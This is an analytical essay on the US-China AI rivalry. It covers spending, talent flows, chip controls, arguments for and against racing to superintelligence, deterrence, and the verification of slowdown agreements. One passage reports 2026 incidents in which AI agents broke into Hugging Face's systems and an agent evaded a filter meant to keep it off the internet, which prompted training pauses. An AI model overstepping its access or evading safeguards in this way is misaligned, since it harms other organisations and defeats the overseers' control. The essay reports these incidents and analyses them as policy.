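Another American company reached each level two to four months after OpenAI, and the first Chinese company reached it five to eight months after OpenAI. Some models missed a level by less than a tenth of a point, so the exact dates mean little, but the order is the same in every row. If OpenAI fears losing customers to a better model, Google and Anthropic are more immediate threats than Chinese companies.

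One weakness of this comparison is that these companies learn from one another, so without OpenAI the others would have been slower too. China could also influence American companies without overtaking them, if fear of China brought them funding they would not otherwise have had.

### What companies told investors

Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta does not seem to have followed events in China. Together they spent roughly $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023. Their spending rose by more than 60 percent in 2024, to $246 billion, and by 67 percent in 2025, and they plan to raise it by another 77 percent in 2026. The large increases began the year after ChatGPT became popular, before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and R1 changed the rate of growth only slightly, if at all.

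Executives give investors commercial reasons for this spending. In July 2024, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet said that investing too little was a much greater risk than investing too much. Amazon and Microsoft repeatedly said in 2024 and 2025 that customer demand for AI computing exceeded what the companies could supply.

Companies talk about AI differently to politicians than to investors. In January 2025, Microsoft announced its plan to spend $80 billion on data centres in an essay addressed largely to policymakers, which also urged Washington to help American AI spread abroad before Chinese AI did. When it spoke to investors later that month, it justified its spending mainly by demand and by contracts it had already signed. Mark Zuckerberg did bring up DeepSeek on Meta's investor call the same week. He said the world would settle on one open-source standard and that it should be American, but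 he thought it was too early to tell what R1 meant for Meta's investment in infrastructure.

Companies' statements to investors are better evidence than their statements to Congress, because misleading investors is illegal. They are still imperfect evidence, since shareholders want to hear about customers, and an executive who privately worried about China would probably talk about customers anyway.

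### If a fifth of the spending depended on China

Nobody has measured how much American AI spending exists only because of China. Suppose it is 20 percent, a number chosen only to show how the calculation works.

Without the rivalry, the four companies would then plan to spend $580 billion in 2026 instead of $725 billion. To get from $580 billion to $725 billion, spending has to grow by a factor of 1.25. If it grows by 77 percent a year, this takes

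ln(1.25) / ln(1.77) ≈ 0.4 years,

or a little under five months. Other shares give other delays:

| Share of spending that depends on China (assumed) | Delay in reaching a given level of spending |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 month |
| 10% | 2 months |
| 20% | 5 months |
| 40% | 11 months |

The delay is short because spending is growing so quickly. Between 2021 and 2024 it grew by about 24 percent a year, and at that rate the same 20 percent would mean a delay of just over a year. If the boom ends, any extra money from the rivalry will matter more.

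Capability does not rise in proportion to spending. Gan assumes that four times the research compute doubles the pace of progress. If so, a laboratory with 20 percent less research compute would progress about 11 percent more slowly, taking about 13 and a half months to make a year's progress.

Twenty percent is probably too high. The government's own AI spending is tiny by comparison, so nearly all of the 20 percent would have to be private money. The companies have not told their investors about anything on that scale.

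Lighter rules have probably not sped up AI progress much so far. The federal government had few binding rules on AI development to remove, and progress at the frontier had already accelerated before Trump took office. Faster permits and access to electricity could matter more for data centres that open later in the decade.

### Chinese methods and open models

When DeepSeek released R1, it also described how it had trained the model, which OpenAI had not done for o1. University groups and small companies could therefore learn more from R1 than from o1. DeepSeek gave an existing model problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded it for getting them right. Within days, researchers at Berkeley had used a similar method to teach a small model to solve number puzzles, for less than $30 of computing time.

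The leading American laboratories needed R1 less. Google had released a reasoning version of Gemini in December and released another the day after R1. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February, which left little time to respond to R1. Meta was behind and, according to Axios, alarmed, but its Llama 4, released in April, still scored about 7 points below R1. Chinese engineering may have saved American laboratories some money since then, though they rarely say which methods they use.

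Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, report that many American start-ups now use the Chinese models Kimi and Qwen because they perform well for their price. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, argues that open models have consistently caught up with the frontier within months, and that they are the main way countries without a frontier laboratory get access to advanced AI. This access is probably the rivalry's largest contribution to progress outside the two countries. But DeepSeek and Alibaba might well have published their models even if the two governments had been friendly, because openness helps a company that is little known abroad attract users.

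### What happened to the scientists

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to investigate the theft of technology for the Chinese government. It brought more than 20 cases against scientists of Chinese descent, most of which ended in acquittals or hung juries, according to Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*. The department closed the programme in early 2022.

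*Caught in the crossfire*, by Xie, Lin and colleagues, used the addresses on scientific papers to find scientists of Chinese descent who had started their careers in the United States and then left. The number leaving rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and departures increased by 75 percent after the China Initiative began, according to a summary in Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*. The share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 percent to 67 percent over the same period. Of the 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States surveyed for the paper, 72 percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. Among those with federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more.

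Chinese universities were also offering more money and better laboratories during these years, so the initiative was not the only cause. Counts of returning scientists vary with the method. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) describes another Stanford study, which found that 1,409 scientists returned to China from all other countries in 2022. That is fewer than the roughly 1,750 that Xie and colleagues counted moving there from the United States alone in 2021.

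Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, tried to separate the effect of political tension from the general rise of Chinese science by comparing people whom the tension should have affected with similar people whom it should not. Their main results for science and engineering after 2016 were these:

- Ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead.
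- Those who did study in the United States became 4 percent less likely to stay afterwards.
- Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States published 8 to 11 percent less, and were 10 percent more likely to stop publishing altogether.
- Researchers in China who had relied on American work published about as much as before, though they cited recent American research less.

The changes began two years before the China Initiative and also affected people it was unlikely to target, such as ethnically Chinese scientists from other countries. Flynn and colleagues conclude that scientists were reacting to general hostility as well as to particular policies. Their study identifies ethnicity from names, which is bound to produce some errors. But Jia and Roberts, who studied more than 113,000 scientists, also found that output fell among those who had previously worked with colleagues in China,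 compared with those whose foreign partners were elsewhere.

Joint work also declined. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) links political tension to a fall between 2018 and 2021 in the number of authors who listed both an American and a Chinese institution. An analysis for *Nature* put the fall at more than 20 percent in three years.

These studies cover science in general, and AI seems to have suffered less. Stanford's AI Index found that the number of joint AI papers by American and Chinese researchers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. It still grew by 2 percent in 2021, the slowest growth of the period. The departures that Xie and colleagues counted were most common in the life sciences. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 leading AI researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions,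 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

Attracting new researchers may be a bigger problem for the United States than keeping the ones it has. Researchers who took their first degrees in China made up 29 percent of the authors in a 2019 sample from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and nearly half in 2022. Over the same period, the share of authors at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent. This suggests that more Chinese researchers are staying at home, although the study of the 2022 conference included no figure for this.

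A researcher's move from one country to the other matters less to the pace of AI worldwide than it does to either government. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went back to China, founded Moonshot in 2023 and now publishes models that American companies use. The world loses more when frightened scientists work less or stop sharing ideas. That loss may not occur at the companies that build frontier models, since Flynn and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sim and Hong in which tension made skilled Chinese immigrants in American private companies work harder.

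### Chips, secrecy and repeated work

The chip controls slow the world's progress much less than China's, because they mostly shift chips to other buyers instead of reducing the total supply. Nvidia says that other customers are waiting for whatever China does not buy. Suppose American laboratories have 90 chips and Chinese laboratories have 10, and the controls move 5 from China to America. If four times the chips double the pace of progress, as Gan assumes, the American pace rises by about 3 percent and the Chinese pace falls by about 29 percent. The controls may therefore have slightly sped up progress at the frontier while making it harder for China to keep up.

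AI companies have become more secretive, but they were keeping secrets from each other before they worried much about China. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition and safety. Google and Anthropic were the competitors most able to use that information. Concern about distillation, including by Chinese companies, is a newer reason for American companies to hide their models' reasoning.

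Secrecy also leads to duplicated work. DeepSeek had to work out for itself how to train a reasoning model because OpenAI had not explained how it trained o1. But Google and Anthropic had to do the same, so most of this duplication would have happened even without the US-China rivalry. DeepSeek then published its method, which spared other laboratories some of the work.

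## Does the rivalry cost safety, and could both countries slow down?

The rivalry has given American politicians a reason to refuse some safety rules, but nobody has measured how much it has reduced safety. A joint slowdown is possible in principle. By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold talks, to warn each other about serious incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions. They had not agreed to limit how fast either country develops AI.

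### The argument for racing

The argument for racing to superintelligence usually has four premises:

- The first country to build superintelligence will be able to dominate the others.
- China would use that power to entrench authoritarian rule.
- China will try to build it whatever the United States does.
- A large American lead would leave time to make the technology safe.

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei did the most to spread the argument, in essays published in 2024. Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, that democracies need "a healthy lead" to have any margin of error when superintelligence arrives. He also thought that only American leadership could realistically produce a treaty to stop superintelligence from spreading. Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage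 in AI, then use military superiority as one source of leverage and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported the coalition.

Amodei has since put more weight on caution. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he wrote in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He still wanted chip controls on China, along with safety research and transparency rules.

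Three papers criticize the argument for racing in detail: *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman; *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025); and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. The last two share two authors, so the three papers are not fully independent. But they use a good method, which is to accept many of the racers' assumptions and examine whether racing would still make sense.

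### Would the winner dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country might gain a decisive advantage only from a huge lead, such as having level 30 when its rival has level 15. Racers tend to assume that, at some level, a lead of one level is enough.

A gap that large would be hard to create, because rivals can distil a leader's models or steal them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only level 5 would stop a determined and well-resourced state.

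Even a large advantage may not let a country impose its will. In a LessWrong post, Mateusz, who worked with the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed. He also cites the islanders of North Sentinel, in the Bay of Bengal, who have driven off visitors with stone-age weapons, but this example is weaker because no modern state has had much reason to conquer them.

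Supporters of racing can reply that an AI able to improve itself would give the leader an advantage unlike any in history. Katzke and Futerman argue that this advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals who saw it coming would either match it or stop it. But sudden improvement would also leave researchers the least time to learn how to control the AI. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's if it escaped control.

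This is the best part of the case against racing, because without the assumption of a sudden advantage, racers would have much less reason to hurry. It is a weaker argument against ordinary American policy, since a government can want to stay ahead of China in technology without believing that anyone will dominate the world. Katzke and Futerman treat staying ahead as a separate aim.

### Misuse and war

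Katzke and Futerman agree that an American-dominated world would be preferable to a Chinese-dominated one if the United States stayed democratic, but they doubt that it would. The few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. A race adds to the danger because the winner would have built the system quickly and in secret, with little public oversight. Winning therefore might not protect what Aschenbrenner wants to protect, although this does not make the two outcomes equally bad.

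The premise that China will race anyway is doubtful too. Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, but there is much less evidence that the government is. If Beijing has not decided to pursue it, American racing could persuade it to. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a commentary by Edemilson Paraná in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, describes this danger as a cycle in which American restrictions encourage China to become self-reliant, and China's progress then convinces Washington that it needs tighter restrictions. The magazine has an obvious interest in publishing this account, but the argument is essentially Jervis's security dilemma, and American critics of the race say much the same.

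The race could also lead to war. Katzke and Futerman argue that an American project would face a dilemma. If Chinese spies could steal its results, China would keep up and the United States would gain little. If they couldn't, China might attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways out. China might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no reason to race. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely for something so large. Or China might think it can win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

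A war game they cite gives some support for this, because countries that fell behind regularly resorted to military force, though the players risked nothing. Rendall and his co-authors are more doubtful in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centres that seem harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

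### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a lead can "cash in" part of it by slowing down to do safety work. But getting that lead may use up more time than the lead provides.

Suppose AI would normally take 12 months to pass through some dangerous range of capability, and racing doubles the pace. Safety researchers then have 6 months to study models in that range instead of 12. If racing also adds 4 months to a country's lead, and the country uses all of that time for safety work, the researchers have 10 months in total. Racing would have to add more than 6 months to the lead to give them more time than they would have had without it.

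Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the general point without these numbers. They add that much safety research tests for dangerous abilities, and that a warning is of little use to a laboratory that feels unable to stop.

People who favor racing reasonably reply that some safety problems may only become visible in powerful models, and that those models may do much of the safety research themselves. If so, the number of months available for safety research matters less than how much good research AI systems can do in each month. But a country in a race will also want to use those systems to build the next model.

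A lead over China would not by itself let an American company slow down, because American companies also compete with each other. If OpenAI spent six months on safety, Google or Anthropic, which have usually been only two to four months behind, would probably pass it before any Chinese company did. To use the lead over China for safety, American companies would have to slow down together, which would require an agreement among them or a law.

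### When holding back pays

Much of this dispute is about how each side values the outcomes. The table shows one country's payoffs, first in the racers' view as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, then in the two critical papers. The last row follows from the numbers above it.

| | Racers' view | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
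| You race alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| You hold back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of the rival holding back that makes it worth doing the same | None is high enough | None is high enough | More than 11% |

The numbers are illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to look only at their order. But even judged by order alone, a country in their version never does worse by racing, and does better if the rival might race. This is a problem for their conclusion that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

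Their argument depends on the claim that each country's choice affects the other's. If racing makes the rival certain to race, racing is worth 1. Holding back is worth more as long as the rival has a better than one-in-three chance of holding back too. They also expect cooperation to bring benefits of its own, which would raise the value of holding back together.

Katzke and Futerman get a result much more favorable to holding back because they assume that building superintelligence alone is nearly as bad as losing. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above about 11 percent. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that threshold would rise to 50 percent. If it were worth 10 or more, no level of trust would be enough. Someone who is confident of controlling superintelligence will therefore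 see a prisoner's dilemma where Katzke and Futerman see a problem of trust, and better diplomacy will not settle that disagreement.

### Threatening each other's data centres

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence as an alternative to racing. Schmidt and Wang had earlier cited China as a reason to hurry, and Wang said in 2023 that America had to "move fastest".

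Hendrycks and his co-authors called the proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a country that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would start with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres only as a last resort. Expecting this, neither side would try. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that threatening a rival's project is cheaper and more reliable than trying to finish first.

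Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the idea seriously but see several weaknesses:

- Sabotage may stop working as laboratories improve their security, partly with the help of AI. Only missiles would then be left, and threatening to use them is much more dangerous.
- A government might wrongly believe that a particular data centre was training a forbidden model, and attack it.
- Deterrence works only if both governments already believe that superintelligence is extremely dangerous or gives its owner a decisive advantage. A government that did not believe this would not expect an attack.
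- Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do the same work in smaller, scattered data centres that are harder to find and hit.

The third weakness looks the most serious in 2026. Some American officials have called imminent AGI a distraction, and the Chinese government has said little about what it would consider intolerable. The line is also unclear because a training run for a superintelligence might look like one for the next commercial model, whereas a nuclear test is easy to recognise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could buy time in an emergency, but they can't say whether it would carry a higher risk of nuclear war than a race.

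### What has happened to safety so far

Trump has repeatedly cited China when refusing to restrain AI, as he did when he briefly postponed his order on testing new models in May 2026. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He still wanted a large lead over China, to give American companies room to slow down. Trump replied that the country needed only a smart president to rein in AI. He also wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that America was leading China and would continue to lead.

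These are clear cases of the rivalry being used against safety measures. Without the rivalry, the measures might still not have gone ahead, because Trump dislikes regulation in general and the companies had their own objections.

Competition has also weakened at least one company's promises. Anthropic used to say that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that under Anthropic's new policy, the company would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. Its closest competitors are American, so the rivalry with China can explain only part of the change.

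American laboratories paused some training in 2026 without waiting for China. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. In September, an agent in another training run got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI then paused training its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

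The August pause set OpenAI back only slightly relative to China, since two weeks is about 6 percent of an eight-month lead. The setback was larger relative to American competitors, because a model typically holds the top score for only about seven weeks. The pauses show that a laboratory can stop when its own systems alarm it, even in a race, but they are poor evidence that it would stop for a year.

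China does restrain its own AI companies, contrary to a common claim. Schmidt said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation", but within two years its regulators were requiring companies to get approval before offering chatbots to the public. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Most of these rules concern a model's output and how people might misuse it, not the risk that people could lose control of it. Official Chinese guidance on AI safety now discusses that risk but is not binding.

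Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. Zhipu signed an international set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set covering testing and transparency. As with the American companies' promises, the real test is whether the companies keep them when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

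### What the governments have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had made such a statement about AI. Neither side had to give up much, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision.

Trump and Xi went further on procedure when they met in Washington in September 2026, setting up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). This leaves open whether a laboratory would have to report losing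 control of a model for an afternoon.

The two governments described the talks differently. According to the Chinese account in Beijing Review, the leaders agreed to draw on each other's strengths "rather than guard against each other" and to work together to prevent the misuse of AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, stressed the limits of dialogue, writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejecting any "globalist scheme of control".

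On 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech in New York that the United States expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. According to the same report, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails at the September meeting because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

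The leaders met again later that month in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

| Meeting | What the leaders agreed | Where it appears |
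|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | A White House fact sheet; China also announced a dialogue |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's interview |

The Shenzhen understanding is much broader and much vaguer than the one from Lima. A commander who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is still formally involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He said that China's armed forces want AI precisely so that they can decide faster than their opponents. The American defence secretary's slogan that "speed wins" suggests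 a similar aim.

None of these agreements limits training runs, data centres or the release of models. In Shenzhen, Trump said his government opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, but added that "we have to be careful". The agreements could still make a later slowdown easier, because officials who already exchange test results would have some idea of what the other side can do.

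### Could they check each other's data centres?

Neither government is likely to slow down unless it can tell whether the other has. Verification would start with chips, as export controls do, because the largest AI projects need a great many of them, housed in buildings that satellites can see. Inspectors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices on the chips could provide further evidence.

Arms control often fails because inspection reveals too much. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman draw on, found that states need enough transparency to detect cheating but not so much that it exposes their military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the technology has not yet spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman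 think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need unusually large data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product.

This seems too optimistic. The companies most likely to build superintelligence use the same kinds of chips to serve ordinary customers, often in the same buildings. Inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

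One way to do this is "compute accounting", which compares the work an operator declares with the work its chips could have done. A data centre that runs 100,000 chips for 30 days uses 72 million chip-hours. If inspectors could account for only 96 percent of them, the other 2.9 million would be slightly more than DeepSeek reported using to train V3. A small gap in the accounting could therefore hide a large project, although a frontier model in 2026 would need much more than V3 did.

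*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification so that one method can make up for the failures of another. It covers problems such as hidden backdoors in chips, work that an operator does twice, and repeated calculations that do not come out exactly the same. It also discusses how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, which would be especially hard in China. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

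Verification would also get harder with time. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, and better methods halve that number every year. After five years it would need about 3,000, not many more than the 2,048 that DeepSeek used for V3. An agreement based on counting chips would probably have to lower its limits repeatedly. It could delay superintelligence for some years but not prevent it permanently.

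### How much cheating could they tolerate?

Verification does not have to be perfect. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if it stops. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will go ahead. Verification would only have to lower the chance of China building it to less than 10 percent to make stopping the better choice.

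An agreement would change that decision if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent. In this example, inspectors would have to stop slightly more than half of the attempts to cheat. A country can tolerate less cheating if it thinks its own project is safer. If the United States thought its own risk of losing control was only 1 percent, inspectors would have to stop more than 95 percent of the attempts.

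Critics of racing disagree about whether an agreement to slow down would need penalties for cheating. Katzke and Futerman think the danger of war would be enough to deter cheating once leaders understood it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want strong penalties, such as severe economic sanctions. It is safer to assume that penalties are needed, because a new leader may be less worried about war than the one who signed the agreement.

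### Why would the leader agree?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The United States is ahead, so it has more to lose from the wrong kind of agreement, and the terms would matter a great deal:

- If only the Americans stopped, Chinese companies could catch up in about eight months, or sooner if they kept copying American methods.
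- If both countries stopped training better models, the American lead would stay roughly where it was. Washington might like this, but Beijing could see it as a way to keep China in second place.
- If both accepted the same cap on the size of training runs, it would bind the Americans first, because they have far more chips. Beijing would have more reason to like this.

A bargain would probably have to combine these. For example, China might accept a freeze in return for more chips for ordinary uses, but it could also use those chips to cheat. The chip controls give Washington something to offer, but they also make it harder for Beijing to believe that an American proposal to slow down is really about safety.

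The best reason for the leading country to accept a slowdown is fear of its own technology. The incidents of 2026 have made that fear more common in American politics. After Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November about losing control of superintelligence, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But the president has taken the opposite position, and a lead gives him little reason to bargain.

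Sharing safety research would be easier, because neither country wants the other to lose control of a superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could serve a similar purpose for AI. It would not require either country to pause development, though a good test might give both a reason to slow down.
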